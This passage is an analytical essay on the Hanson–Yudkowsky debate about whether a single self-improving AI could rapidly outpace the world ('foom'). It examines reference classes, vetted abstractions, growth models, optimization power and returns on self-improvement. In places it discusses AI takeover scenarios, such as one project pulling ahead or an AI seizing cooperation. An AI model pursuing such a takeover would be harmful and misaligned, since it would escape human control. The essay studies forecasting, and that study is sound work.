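By 2021 the phrase had spread well beyond its original meaning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, suggested giving it up altogether. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) he listed things he had heard people call an outside view:

- forecasting from a reference class
- extending a trend
- averaging several methods
- correcting for a suspected bias
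- deferring to a large group, such as experts or markets
- distrusting ideas that sound weird
- starting from a low prior, sometimes just from intuition

Kokotajlo's list of "inside views" was just as varied, and both lists included one well-known model of when AI would arrive. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" still involved a reference class. He objected that the other methods had a good reputation that only reference classes had earned, though he had no objection to the methods themselves, and he asked people to name the one they were using. He reserved "analogy" for comparisons with few cases or loose similarities, after Yudkowsky pointed out that real reference classes must meet a much higher standard. By that standard, Hanson's four jumps are an analogy, or at most a very short trend.

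Some readers wanted to keep the phrase "outside view". One reviewer found the distinction very helpful in practice, and argued that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy" but nobody bans those words. He thought it was enough to ask what someone meant, and had seen the slogan "taboo the outside view" make conversations worse. Kokotajlo called this milder approach sensible but stood by his proposal to taboo the phrase. Another reader agreed that the label had made Hanson's argument sound stronger than it was, but still used it to distinguish reasoning based on patterns from reasoning about mechanisms.

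The blogger Scott Alexander still follows the older habit in *My AI Opinions*. He leaves some room for very late arrival dates because some smart people disagree with him. He calls this "the Outside View argument", but Kokotajlo would call it deference.

### Averaging and weighting

If a forecaster averages across classes because she cannot choose between them, her forecast will depend on how she counts the classes, even when she has learned nothing new about AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she puts the chance of foom at 1% based on the growth jumps, 60% based on life and human minds, and 0% based on each of tool-building teams and prophecies. The average is about 15%. If she treats the teams and the prophecies as one class, of grand plans that came to nothing, the average rises to about 20%. If she instead keeps them separate and adds two more classes at 0%, past AI booms and failed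 software companies, it falls to about 10%.

Averaging forecasts from several reference classes keeps a forecaster from relying entirely on one bad comparison. It works better on questions where the classes roughly agree. Hanson's jumps and Yudkowsky's both suggest very rapid change, but they differ much more over whether one project could keep the gains.

A forecaster who gives more weight to the classes that AI resembles most needs a theory of which similarities matter. AI is like farming in that people can copy a good method, and like the first human minds in that a new kind of thing does the designing. An insurer can learn from thousands of deaths that smoking matters and hair color does not, but the forecaster has only a few past jumps such as these to learn from. Many different sets of weights would fit those jumps equally well and give different forecasts, so the forecaster must defend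 the theory on grounds other than its fit to the past.

Hanson largely accepted this. He wrote in *Parsing The Parable* that anyone who analyzes a set of related cases must judge which to include and which features to compare. For growth, he wanted to take those judgments from economists, who had spent decades studying what speeds up or slows down whole economies.

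## Hanson's demand for tested abstractions

Hanson trusted economists' judgments about growth because he thought people should reason about unfamiliar things with tested abstractions, meaning ones that a community of researchers has found useful on many familiar cases. He usually called them "vetted". Yudkowsky doubted both this rule and Hanson's way of applying it.

### Hammers, markets and empty space

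In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's contrast between surface analogies and inside views, and used a hammer to explain why. To work out how hard a hammer hits, we need its length, the mass of its head and how it recoils. To decide whether to hold it up in a lightning storm, we only need to know that it is long and conducts electricity. To judge it as wall art, we look at its texture and color. Each description ignores almost everything about the hammer, and each is good for one purpose. A mask's similar texture and color balance would matter a great deal to a decorator, but would be irrelevant to someone estimating the burden of carrying the hammer in a tool kit. Hanson concluded that features are not deep or superficial in themselves, and that an abstraction should be judged by whether it gives enough insight for the purpose at hand.

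Two weeks later, in *Test Near, Apply Far*, he explained how to find out. Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said they could, but that anyone who doubted the method should test it on topics that allow many similar forecasts in a short time and comparison with rival methods. Similarly, an astronomer who explains the great voids in distant space with a new kind of matter should first look for that matter nearby.

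His argument has five steps:

1. People can easily invent abstractions, and a vast number of them might apply to any subject.
2. We learn which ones are useful by trying them on cases we know well.
3. Distant cases cannot provide this test, because we know too little about them.
4. We should therefore think about distant cases with abstractions that have worked on nearby ones.
5. For the growth of machine intelligence, most of these should come from the economics of growth and innovation.

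Someone could accept Hanson's demand for tested abstractions and still doubt that economics is the right field to supply them. Hanson chose economics because he thought growth economists studied systems like the one in Yudkowsky's scenario, which is mostly self-contained, speeds up suddenly, and has abilities that depend mainly on what it knows.

Yudkowsky did not really dispute that abstractions are easy to generate. Hanson illustrated the danger of relying on them in *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans* with a start-up whose founders study many models of demand for their product. Nearly all the models predict either very slow or very fast growth. The founders reason that even a 0.1% chance of the fast case justifies a million-dollar investment, because fast growth would return billions. Their arithmetic is fine, but they have ignored how few million-dollar investments ever return billions. Yudkowsky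 answered that Microsoft and Google exist, so no law of nature forbids such growth. Hanson had not claimed otherwise, and the reply does not refute his point that finding a model that predicts explosive growth is weak evidence that such growth will happen.

### Where the categories come from

Yudkowsky replied to the hammer post the next day, in *Whence Your Abstractions?*. He pointed out that in Hanson's examples we learn about the hammer by examining the hammer, whereas Hanson wanted to learn about AI by grouping it with farming and industry. He also asked how we know which features to examine. Hanson had written that the difficulty of carrying a hammer depends on its volume and mass. Yudkowsky added shape, since a thin ten-foot pin has little volume but is annoying to carry. We see this at once because we picture someone carrying it. He concluded that we choose abstractions by reasoning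 about causes, even when we then use them for an outside view.

Yudkowsky distinguished two ways to draw a category. Someone can predict that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock because other people have died after drinking it. Someone who had never seen a poisoning could make the same prediction from knowing how hemlock affects the junctions between nerves and muscles. In Yudkowsky's view, causal models can describe an unprecedented thing if the thing's parts are familiar and only their arrangement is new.

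This reply is more compatible with Hanson's rule than either man suggested. The chemist who predicts Socrates's death is applying concepts she has tested on many other molecules to a new case. By that standard, a causal model of AI would be acceptable if its parts had a similar record, but Yudkowsky's central concept, optimization power, did not.

Hanson answered that he had taken his abstractions from the literature on economic growth, not made up an arbitrary list of events. But treating the arrival of humans, farming and industry as three examples of one kind of event was his own attempt to make sense of those events, and he said he was open to other attempts. Economists' long experience with growth models does not show that this grouping is a good one.

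### Could anyone have foreseen humans?

Yudkowsky then applied the rule to a past event, asking how Hanson would have handled the arrival of human intelligence using only abstractions that someone could have tested beforehand. Hanson said this was very hard to answer because it depended on what else the hypothetical forecasters had seen. He granted that some of them "may well not have had enough to do a decent job".

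Hanson had therefore admitted that his rule could fail on the kind of event they were arguing about, but this does not show that a forecaster would have done better without it. In *The First World Takeover*, Yudkowsky had imagined a disembodied spirit who watches the universe up to the first self-copying molecule and then hears about birds and bees. The spirit would think the speaker was crazy. It would be just as right to dismiss a thousand other strange stories, and before any life had evolved it would have had great difficulty telling which one was true.

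Yudkowsky also asked whether anyone could have used Hanson's advice to foresee the 2008 financial crisis, which a few people predicted well enough to profit from. He later pointed out that some financial models did not allow house prices to fall, and that people had defended these models as industry standard. The crisis is a better case against Hanson because it was recent and well documented. Experts can use an abstraction successfully for years if nothing happens to expose its weak point.

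### Data that fit too many abstractions

In *Underconstrained Abstractions*, Yudkowsky questioned what a successful test proves. He called an abstraction underconstrained when the data that fit it would fit many others equally well. His example came from endogenous growth theory, the branch of economics that tries to explain technological progress instead of taking it as given. In one well-known version, people produce new ideas by combining old ones three at a time. If there are N old ideas, the number of possible combinations is:

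N! / (3! × (N − 3)!)

Ten ideas can be combined three at a time in 120 ways, a hundred ideas in 161,700 ways and a thousand in about 166 million. The combinations soon far outnumber what anyone can explore, so the rate of progress depends on how many people are exploring them.

Yudkowsky pointed out that the data can support only the part of the theory the economist uses, which is that there are more ideas than people to exploit them. Any other theory with plenty of spare ideas would fit the data equally well. Suppose there are 1,000 old ideas and researchers can test 10,000 combinations a year (both numbers are invented). The table compares this theory with one in which ideas combine in pairs, ignoring any new ideas researchers add along the way.

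| How ideas combine | Possible combinations | Time to test them all at 10,000 a year | Time at 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three at a time | 166 million | 16,600 years | 17 years |
| Two at a time | 499,500 | 50 years | 18 days |

For decades, researchers would test 10,000 combinations a year under either theory, so their output could not show which one was right. But if AI made research a thousand times cheaper, they would run out of pairs in 18 days and still have years of triples left. This is why Yudkowsky thought a standard growth model might work for an economy that spends the usual share of its income on research but be a poor guide to one where research had become much cheaper. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, describes a 2017 paper that adds AI to a growth model based on the combination theory to show how AI could speed up growth.

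Yudkowsky thought the records of computer hardware had the same weakness. They are consistent with chips improving as time passes, as companies invest more, or as researchers who think at human speed work on them. These three explanations lead to very different predictions if the researchers start running on the chips. He added that even a forecaster with the right trend may apply it wrongly. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated the brain's computing power and extended the hardware trend to predict when AI would arrive. By 2008 supercomputers were more powerful than Moravec had expected, but there was still no AI.

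Hanson asked whether he should conclude that growth economics was useless as a source of abstractions, or that Yudkowsky's abstractions were just as good. He also said that he was asking people to vet abstractions, which is a lower standard than verifying them. Yudkowsky's own evidence was open to the same criticism. He had argued that natural selection did not meet diminishing returns as it improved brains, partly because a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Hanson thought this evidence was far from sufficient. I think Hanson has the stronger argument about how the two sets of abstractions compare, because underconstraint is worst for the ideas with the least data behind them. But it still leaves economists' models unreliable outside the range of their data.

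### Was Hanson's own model better tested?

Yudkowsky suspected that Hanson was applying the rule unevenly. He asked which vetted abstractions we could use to work out how chips would have improved if, from 1970 on, a computer could have done a human researcher's work. Hanson pointed to a paper he had written in 1998. Yudkowsky read it and found nothing about minds that think faster than people. He asked how many new assumptions someone could add to a standard model before it stopped counting as vetted. His own simple model had researchers running on the chips they design, so that progress keeps speeding up. He thought a fair judge would call it at least as well tested as Hanson's.

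Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* modifies a standard growth model so that computers can replace human workers as well as help them. In the main version, technology improves at a fixed rate and computer prices halve every two years. World output grows by 4.3% a year at first, doubling every 16 years. Once machines can substitute for people, it grows by 45% a year, doubling every 18 months. Economists had used most of the model's parts before, but had never been able to test them on an economy with machine workers.

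He also tried a version with "learning by doing", in which technology improves as people gain experience. Its steady growth rate is:

growth rate = α × (population growth) / (1 − β − φ − γ/(1 − ψ))

Here α, β and γ measure how much human labor, ordinary capital and computers contribute to output. φ measures how strongly experience improves general technology, and ψ measures how strongly it lowers computer prices. Hanson set α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, φ = 0.23 and ψ = 0.89. The denominator is then about 0.088, and output doubles every 16 years, as it does today. When machines take over some human work, α falls and γ rises by the same amount. At α = 0.241, the denominator is only about 0.006 and output doubles every 13 months. At α = 0.24, when machines have taken over only 4% of what human labor contributed, the denominator is negative, so no steady growth rate is possible and growth keeps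 accelerating.

Hanson put this version aside and kept the fixed rate of progress "to remain conservative", because he did not want readers to suspect that his dramatic results came from a peculiar feature of the model. That is a sensible reason for caution, but it has nothing to do with testing. Tested concepts had given him both a large, steady speedup and an endless acceleration, and in the debate he himself called learning by doing the simplest standard model of endogenous growth.

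So Yudkowsky's charge was partly fair, since a model is not less vetted merely because it accelerates. But Hanson had also given specific objections to Yudkowsky's model, such as that it ignored everything about researchers except their speed. The accelerating version of Hanson's model describes a whole economy, so it doesn't show that one project could leave the others behind. I am also wary of any forecast that changes so much when one parameter moves by a thousandth.

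### Who should judge?

Yudkowsky asked Hanson to state his criterion for a vetted model. Hanson answered that most of the blog's readers could not judge which model was better vetted, and that the thousands of specialists who had spent decades working on models of growth were in the best position to say. He suggested asking his colleague Garett Jones, who studied intelligence and growth. Yudkowsky was interested but wanted to know whether Jones had already discussed the issue with Hanson. Jones had seen Hanson's paper and liked it.

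Yudkowsky still doubted that experience with humans qualified these specialists to judge models of other minds. He also wanted to see which parts of a model they considered tested and on what evidence, because otherwise Hanson was just appealing to authority.

In his later post *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson listed ways to test an abstraction, such as checking its claims against examples or comparing it with related abstractions. He wrote that there is no general method and that each academic field has its own. A reader replied that respected communities had been wrong about medicine and physics for centuries, and that both fields improved when people could check ideas against something independent of fashion. The reply supports Yudkowsky's request for evidence, but it gives no reason to prefer a concept that hardly anyone has checked.

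Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute and its coauthors surveyed 69 leading economists about AI, along with AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, somewhat above official forecasts. Yudkowsky had guessed in 2008 that most economists would reject both his model and Hanson's, and these answers are indeed far from 45%. But economists who expect modest growth may just doubt that machines will replace most workers soon, so we can't infer from their forecasts which model they would trust if machines did.

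### Opening the black box

In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, Hanson answered Yudkowsky's complaint about the humanlike "black box" agents in Hanson's models. He found it odd to hear that economists' agents were too human, since people usually complain that they aren't human enough. Economists often assume that people live forever, know everything and make no mistakes, much as physicists assume that surfaces have no friction. A model has to leave out nearly everything, so the useful question is which omissions would mislead us most. He suggested that economists could add copying, backups, different speeds and even a market in parts of minds to their models.

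Researchers' speed is an example of what such an omission can hide. Hanson explained that the simplest economic models use one quantity of labor, which combines the number of workers with their hours, speed and training. Yudkowsky objected that 10,000 researchers cannot do in one year what 100 do in a century, although both groups put in 10,000 years of work, because each generation needs time to build on the best ideas of the last. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat researchers' speed differently. But when Yudkowsky said that enlarging and redesigning minds would matter even more, Hanson replied that his market in mind parts already allowed for it. Economics could represent how easily someone could improve those parts and how much that would help, but it did not supply the values, which were what they had been arguing about.

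Later work by growth economists has the same difficulty. Aghion and colleagues treat AI as the latest stage in 200 years of automation, so that history can guide their models, much as Hanson recommended. They find that output can become infinite in a finite time if AI takes over every task in producing new ideas, a possibility for which they cite Yudkowsky's 2013 report. But if research still needs people for some essential tasks, those tasks can hold back growth however fast the machines become. These results depend on assumptions about automation, and they admit that economists do not know enough to choose some of them.

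The economist Charles Jones, one of the three authors, has since stressed the tasks that hold growth back, which he calls weak links. His *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In related work, summarized in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), he and Christopher Tonetti attribute about half of past growth to automation and use the same model to speculate about AI. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), they find that output might be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Hanson's 1998 paper used concepts from the same field but had output doubling every 18 months. The two forecasts differ mainly because Hanson allowed machines to take over nearly every job.

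Recent models also still contain black boxes. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a standard equation from the economics of innovation that represents the quality of AI software with one number. It acknowledges that this number should cover both doing old tasks more cheaply and doing tasks that no earlier system could do, but then sets the issue aside. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticizes earlier papers for blurring that distinction. It proposes another economic model, almost identical to ones economists already use for automation, and fits it to data on the length of tasks AI can complete. This suggests that people can model what is inside the box while still using economics. However, a takeoff would disrupt steady economic growth, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still lists measuring the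 returns to research when growth is not steady as future work.

### A burden of proof or a bar?

In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson accepted that a new problem may need some new concepts, and objected only to largely ignoring the old ones. He also thought that concepts from AI could influence how people think about other kinds of growth, once they had seen AI substantially improve itself. A stricter rule that barred every untested abstraction would exclude his own 1998 model along with Yudkowsky's, and nobody could say much about machine minds until they arrived.

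I think the remaining burden of proof is reasonable. Someone who proposes a new concept should show that it works on familiar cases and that other concepts that fit equally well would not reverse the conclusion. But economists' concepts have to meet the same burden when a forecaster uses them outside the conditions in which economists tested them. Their record is a good reason to begin with them, but it can't justify great confidence that a sudden takeover by one AI won't happen.

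Yudkowsky offered other safeguards in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* One was to make predictions that sound bold only because people give too much attention to a narrow range of outcomes. He argued that if an AI undergoes foom, it will probably need either fewer than 10¹⁵ sequential computing steps or more than 10¹⁹. At two billion steps a second, that means less than a week or more than a century. The range between is narrow in powers of ten but wide in years, so the prediction depends on an untested choice of scale. Yudkowsky called this version of the argument naive. Another safeguard was to ask himself how worried he would be about having to explain away a failed prediction. That question might well make a forecaster more careful, but nobody else can use it to check whether the forecaster's concepts are any good.

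## Optimization power as an untested concept

Hanson wanted forecasters to use concepts that had already worked on familiar cases, and optimization power had no such record. Yudkowsky regarded natural selection and human thought as two optimization processes, which find very good outcomes among a huge number of mostly worthless ones. Randomly rearranging a car's atoms, for example, would almost certainly produce something that could not travel. Optimization power measures how much better a process does than such random rearrangement. When he and Hanson first clashed in June 2008, Yudkowsky used the idea to explain why life and technology had sped up in the past and why a self-improving AI might speed up far more. Hanson then tried to check that explanation against history.

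### Counting in bits

Yudkowsky published an exact definition that October, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Rank every possible outcome by how much the process favors it, and find the share that rank at least as high as the one it achieved. Then:

optimization power = −log₂(share ranked at least as high)

Optimization power is measured in bits. Suppose an engineer finds the best of 1,024 possible wing shapes, all counted equally. Only 1/1,024 of the shapes are at least that good, so she has achieved 10 bits. The second-best shape would give her 9 bits, because two shapes are at least that good. Each additional bit halves the share of possible results that are at least as good as the one achieved. Someone picking at random would need about 1.1 trillion tries, on average, to match a 40-bit result.

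The number of bits depends heavily on how we describe the problem. If the engineer's catalog also contained about a million useless shapes, bringing the total to 2²⁰, the same choice would be worth 20 bits. If her machines would produce the best shape a quarter of the time without any guidance, it would be worth only 2 bits. If she wanted a cheap wing and the shape she chose was the 512th cheapest of the original 1,024, it would be worth 1 bit.

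Yudkowsky wanted the probabilities to describe what would happen if nothing were optimizing. These are easy to estimate for shuffled letters but very hard for a city, since nobody knows what would be there without evolution or people. An observer must also work out what the process prefers. Yudkowsky proposed inferring preferences from behavior, but only when this makes the behavior easier to predict. We can predict a coin that always lands heads without saying that it prefers heads. Two days later, in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he conceded that nobody can measure optimization power on a real-world problem. He still thought it useful as an ideal that practical methods could approximate.

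Readers soon found cases where the number seemed wrong. One reader, Toby, compared two programs that each print 10 million binary digits. The first must make every digit the same as its neighbors. Only all zeros or all ones will work, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The second must produce a music file that sounds nice. Many more outputs would work, so success scores fewer bits, even though the first program takes a few lines and the second would be very hard to write. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people see the short program at once. It would be the harder task for a searcher that could only try random strings and learn whether each one passed. He thought that measuring how impressive a solution is would require something more complicated, built on top of this measure.

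Another reader imagined an AI that only wants a coin not to land heads on its next toss. It can achieve at most about one bit of optimization power, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds machinery around a star to make sure the coin is gone. This is a serious limitation for a forecaster of foom, who wants to know how much of the world an AI could overturn, because the measure only shows how well the AI did by its own ranking of outcomes.

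Hanson asked what distinguished optimization power from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. A village idiot who learns the password to a huge bank account can achieve more than Einstein. Yudkowsky answered that raw bits were not the same as intelligence, which he defined as *efficient* optimization across many domains. He had suggested dividing the bits by the resources used, but Hanson said this made little sense, and Yudkowsky agreed that it was naive. If one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing steps and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, both get 40 bits per trillion steps. But the 80-bit target is about a trillion times smaller, so the second mind is probably much better designed.

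Hanson preferred a production function, an equation that relates output to inputs. Yudkowsky doubted that this would work for a whole mind, because economists compare inputs by their market prices, and somebody has to be clever enough to set those prices. He accepted that he might only be able to rank some minds above others, without scoring them.

*the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes Hanson's question further by arguing that power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get many people to cooperate, and much less from brilliant scheming. A president can bring about very improbable outcomes because millions of people accept the government as legitimate. If that is right, much of what looks like one mind's optimization power belongs to a society, and a clever AI would have to earn that cooperation, seize it or do without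 it.

### A search that improves the searcher

Yudkowsky's history of life uses the concept more loosely, without counting bits. He separated the object level, the things being improved, from the meta level, the process that improves them. Before humans evolved, cats and butterflies were on the object level and natural selection was on the meta level. A cat is far more complicated than the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection that produced it, but better cats did not make that cycle work better. Yudkowsky called such a meta level "protected".

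Human progress has been similar. Each discovery opens the way to others, but researchers still make them with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had. Yudkowsky compared this to someone leaping between islands, where good islands tend to lie near better ones but the traveler never grows better legs. Sex was the clearest exception in biology, since it let natural selection combine genes from two parents and so changed how it searches. Writing and science did something similar for human thought, although he considered their effect on the brain shallow.

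A fully self-improving AI could rewrite everything that determined how it searched. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a laborer pushing a wheelbarrow. If the laborer moves at a constant speed, a graph of distance against time is a straight line. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance x already covered, the distance grows exponentially:

dx/dt = cx, so x = x₀eᶜᵗ

This alone would not produce foom, because the world economy already grows roughly exponentially. An AI would need a much larger c, or feedback that is stronger than proportional. Yudkowsky expected an AI's curve to be flat below some threshold of ability, where the AI would be too weak to make much progress on rewriting itself, and explosive above it.

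In *Life's Story Continues*, Yudkowsky attributed the speed of a search to three factors. The slope is the number and size of the improvements close at hand. Resources include the number of animals in a population or the computing power available to a program. Efficiency is how much searching those resources allow, which depends on how the process works. A useful mutation will turn up sooner in a larger wolf population, for example. Yudkowsky guessed, without doing the math, that the speed of evolution rises with the logarithm of the population until every nearby mutation has occurred. Going from 1,000 wolves to 10,000 would then help as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. He noted that biologists could test this in a laboratory.

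The theory also explains why Yudkowsky disliked Hanson's forecast that the economy would soon double every month or so. If the next big invention was a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe in a doubling time of about seven years. If it was a self-improving AI with advanced nanotechnology, he thought a month could be far too slow. Hanson answered that his estimate covered all the possible inventions together, and that neither of them had claimed full AI would come next.

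### Hanson's test

Hanson thought Yudkowsky had given no theoretical argument for putting so much weight on the meta level, but that his view did seem to make predictions about the past. He called it "meta-level determinism" and took it to rank innovations by how much they speed up growth:

1. A new dominant optimization process, such as natural selection, human brains with culture, or full AI.
2. A change to the protected level of such a process, such as cells, sex, writing or science.
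3. An object-level innovation that opens the way to others.

He first compared this ranking with five dramatic events in the fossil record. The table's last column gives Yudkowsky's later interpretation of each event.

| Event | Billion years ago | Yudkowsky's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 | Opened up many new improvements; a meta-level change only if you choose to call it one |
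| Threadlike cells without a nucleus | 3.5 | Unimportant |
| Single cells with a nucleus | 1.8 | Unimportant |
| Sexual reproduction | 1.1 | The clearest meta-level change |
| Animals with many cells | 0.6 | Opened up a huge range of designs but left natural selection much the same |

Hanson counted perhaps two of the five on his second level and none on the first. Human culture, which should have been one of the largest changes, was much less noticeable in the fossils. He admitted that the fossil record was too poor for a close match and concluded only that it did not strongly support the ranking.

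He had better data on the arrival of humans, farming and industry. All three had sped up growth by roughly similar amounts, but the ranking implied that the arrival of humans should have had a much bigger effect than the other two. He also doubted that meta-level changes had caused the later jumps. Writing appeared at around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and their writing did little to help grow crops. He thought farming more plausibly began once people knew enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without being especially useful. He guessed that industry depended on networks of specialists, which could form only in a large and dense economy.

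Hanson's comparison also has a weakness, because his series of growth modes tracks brain size before humans and the size of the economy afterwards, so the first jump could look larger or smaller if he measured it another way. Still, he identified specific cases where Yudkowsky's theory seemed to imply something that the historical record does not support.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky felt that Hanson had overinterpreted him. He had not thought of farming when he listed major innovations, but he sketched how it might fit his theory. Farming supported about a hundred times as many people, and its surpluses later sustained cities and specialized professions, where writing began. He suspected that someone who spends a lifetime on one topic achieves more than a hundred farmers who think about it occasionally. This explanation is plausible, but he came up with it after Hanson raised farming,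 so it is not much evidence for the theory. Hanson found specialization a more promising cause than writing but still did not see how it would work.

Hanson then asked why, if past speedups had no particular connection with meta-level changes, anyone should worry that a future meta-level change would cause a speedup.

Yudkowsky gave his main answer in November in *Observing Optimization*, where he argued that growth in population or output does not measure the speed of a search. Suppose a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy each day but is 20% better at hunting. It will replace the old kind, but the same supply of rabbits will feed about 9% fewer wolves, so the population shrinks even though natural selection has produced a better hunter. Better weapons can likewise leave fewer people alive, and in some industries a cheaper way to make a product adds almost nothing to profits because competitors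 soon adopt it.

Biologists have had similar trouble measuring progress. Yudkowsky cited George Williams, who questioned the usual measures in the 1960s. The liver fluke, a supposedly simple parasite, swims to a snail, goes through several more forms inside it, and then waits on a blade of grass for a sheep to eat it. A mammal has a simpler life cycle and is not obviously more advanced. Yudkowsky expected sexual reproduction to spread useful adaptations faster and let a species maintain more genetic information. But he could not say whether it should lead to more new species or fewer, so he did not think anyone could read its effect directly from fossils.

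Hanson was unimpressed. He hoped Yudkowsky could connect his abstractions to other data if not to the historical record, because otherwise he could not see how Yudkowsky could be very confident in them. Yudkowsky replied that this depended on how demanding the question was. Predicting a doubling time would take a close fit to data, he said, but some questions are easy, such as whether there should be rabbit fossils from before the Cambrian period, or whether the curves fall in the narrow range that would allow a smooth, slow takeoff.

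### A rescue or a retreat?

The wolf example invalidates Hanson's test as he ran it, because a theory about how fast a process finds new designs need not predict population sizes. Yudkowsky also named things that biologists could measure instead, such as how quickly a new adaptation replaces an old one after conditions change. But he gave no such measurements for the origin of sex or human culture, so his theory remained untested on those cases.

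His November posts made the theory harder to refute in other ways. He now said that object-level innovations could be huge, and that growth could accelerate exponentially without any change on the meta level. So neither a big jump without a meta-level change nor a meta-level change without a visible jump would count against the theory. He also could not decide which level DNA belonged to, and joked that his abstractions were already breaking down.

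He had a reasonable explanation for why history offers so few clear cases. Evolution cannot plan ahead, so a change that would speed it up for the next thousand generations will die out unless it helps the animals that carry it within a generation or two. The rarity of meta-level changes therefore does not show that they are weak, but it leaves very few examples from which to learn how strong they are.

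The theory still implies that a meta-level change speeds up a search if everything else stays the same, which biologists could test by comparing sexual and asexual populations. Hanson accepted a mild version of this, agreeing that meta-level innovations may well be bigger on average. Foom depends on the much stronger claim that an AI able to redesign itself will usually stall or explode and seldom do anything in between. The fossil record and the history of farming cannot confirm this claim, since on Yudkowsky's own account nothing in them redesigned itself in this way. His comparison with Precambrian rabbits is too generous to his theory, because he had no measured curve from which to judge how narrow the middle range was.

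### Programs that changed themselves

Software provides more direct evidence. An optimizing compiler turns a program into machine code that runs faster, and since the compiler is itself a program, a programmer could run it on its own code. Yudkowsky supposed that this made the compiler 20% faster and that it used the extra time to find more improvements. If each gain led to another one-fifth as large, the total speedup would rise from 20% to 24%, then 24.8%, and level off at 25%.

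EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, came closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. It worked with rules of thumb, some of which could change other rules or even themselves. For example, it began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to extremes. It became champion of the war game *Traveller* without having played a human before. Yudkowsky considered it more recursive, in an important sense, than humans or natural selection. Yet it eventually ran out of useful changes to make, even with Lenat helping to prune its rules.

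This supports Hanson's warning that being able to change one's own meta level does not bring the wisdom to change it usefully. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked insight, the kind of abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier, as calculus did. Lenat thought it lacked everyday knowledge, which led him to spend years building a huge store of it called Cyc, and Hanson found his explanation quite plausible. The difference affects whether one project could pull ahead of the rest, because a small team might have a crucial insight first but would find it harder to build a vast store of knowledge alone.

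Hanson also asked why Yudkowsky called only changes to a mind's design "recursive", when people have often found new improvements that helped them improve everything else. Yudkowsky responded with a parable in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008). A man buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, spends the payments, and thinks he has discovered the power of compound interest. After 50 years he still gets $500 a year. If he had reinvested every payment at the same rate, he would be getting about $5,700. The parable shows why a single improvement is not enough, but it does not show that only minds can reinvest, since an economy that uses its profits to build better factories does so too.

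### From bits to returns

Later writers have had trouble measuring optimization, and so have people who started from other definitions. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Hibbard (2008) showed that their formal measure is biased unless it is based on a restricted class of idealized computers. Yudkowsky faces a similar problem in deciding which outcomes to count and how to weight them. In a 2012 discussion, *How to measure optimisation power*, a critic called Yudkowsky's version "of little practical use" and preferred a test based on Legg's work. Another participant defended Yudkowsky's version, saying it already accounts implicitly for resources such as computing time.

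In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, mattmacdermott (2023) was still comparing proposed measures more than a decade after the original definition. He hoped for something like Claude Shannon's theory of information, which made a vague idea measurable in bits across many settings. One difficulty is separating a single achievement from a lasting ability. A machine that always solves a puzzle with eight equally likely states achieves 3 bits. If it solves two such puzzles, it achieves 6 bits, although it has not become more capable. A reader of Yudkowsky's original post suggested averaging over the results a machine could be expected to produce, which would keep its score at 3 bits per puzzle.

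Even a perfect measure of this kind would not settle the argument about foom, because it would show how capable an AI was without showing how much harder the next improvement would be. Yudkowsky turned to this second question in his 2013 report, where he called it the problem of returns on cognitive reinvestment. He asked what an AI gains in ability when it puts its existing ability into better algorithms or more computing power. As in his earlier comparison with a chain reaction, k stands for how many further improvements each improvement leads to. He described three possibilities:

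- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each further gain requires exponentially more work. If 100 units of work bring a return of log₁₀(100), or 2 units, reinvesting those 2 raises the return only to about 2.009, and further rounds add almost nothing.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI gradually speeds up the world economy, and no single AI contributes more than a small part of the progress.
- **Explosion (k well above 1, with quick returns).** An AI rewrites its software or gets hold of more computers, and uses the gains at once to find others.

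The speed of the returns matters as much as their size. In the first nuclear reactor, in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the reaction took two minutes to double only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If k had been 1.0006 without those delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that had to wait for new chip factories would improve much more slowly than one that could improve by editing its own code.

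For the explosion, Yudkowsky argued that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he called this argument incredibly oversimplified. For combustion, he pointed out that the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, although people have reinvested their discoveries all along. That steady growth weakens his 2008 suggestion that feedback would almost always fizzle or explode, unless direct changes to a mind's design really are a special case.

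The report also partly met Hanson's demand for tests. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its assumed returns as equations and say which versions history had already ruled out. He asked whether k was above 1 for a whole population of AIs as well as for a single one, so it could be above 1 for the world while no project got far ahead.

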